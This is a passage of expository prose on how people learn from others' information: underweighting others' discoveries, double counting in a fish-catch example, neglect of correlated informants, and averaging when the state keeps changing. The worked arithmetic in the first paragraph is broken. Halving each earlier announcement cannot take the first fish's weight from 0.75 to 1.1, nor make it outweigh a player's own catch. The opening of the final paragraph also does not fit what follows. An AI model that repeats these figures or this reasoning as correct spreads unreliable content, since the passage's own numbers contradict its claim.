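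The two errors can occur together. In three experiments, Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026, *Not Learning from Others*) found that people respond much less to information someone else discovered than to equally relevant information they discovered themselves, even when they watch the other person discover it. Underweighting others' information this way slows double counting but doesn't stop it. If each player in the fish example gave every earlier announcement half its proper weight, the first fish would count 0.5 times for the second player, 0.75 for the third and 1.1 for the fourth, so by the fourth player it would outweigh the player's own catch.

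People are better at spotting shared sources in some situations than in others. *Majority rules*, a review of how people combine opinions, reports that people consistently ignore correlations between informants, whether they learn of these through statistics or past opinions. In experiments summarised in *Agenda Setting and The Emperor's New Clothes* (Richardson, Davis and Keil, 2025), people trusted a unanimous group just as much when its members had heard one another's answers as when they had answered privately. But adults came close to the correct Bayesian answer in *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience*, where it was clear whether the informants had all seen the same event or each a different one. Richardson and colleagues also point out that informants' influence on one another can make a consensus more reliable, for example when only the first speakers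 know anything about the subject.

In all these tasks, the answer stays the same. According to *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018), simple averaging can estimate a fixed quantity quite precisely, but if the quantity keeps changing, people have to correct for what their neighbours' estimates have in common because of past learning. Simple averaging is thus harder to rely on in changing environments like those in Rogers's model and most of its successors.
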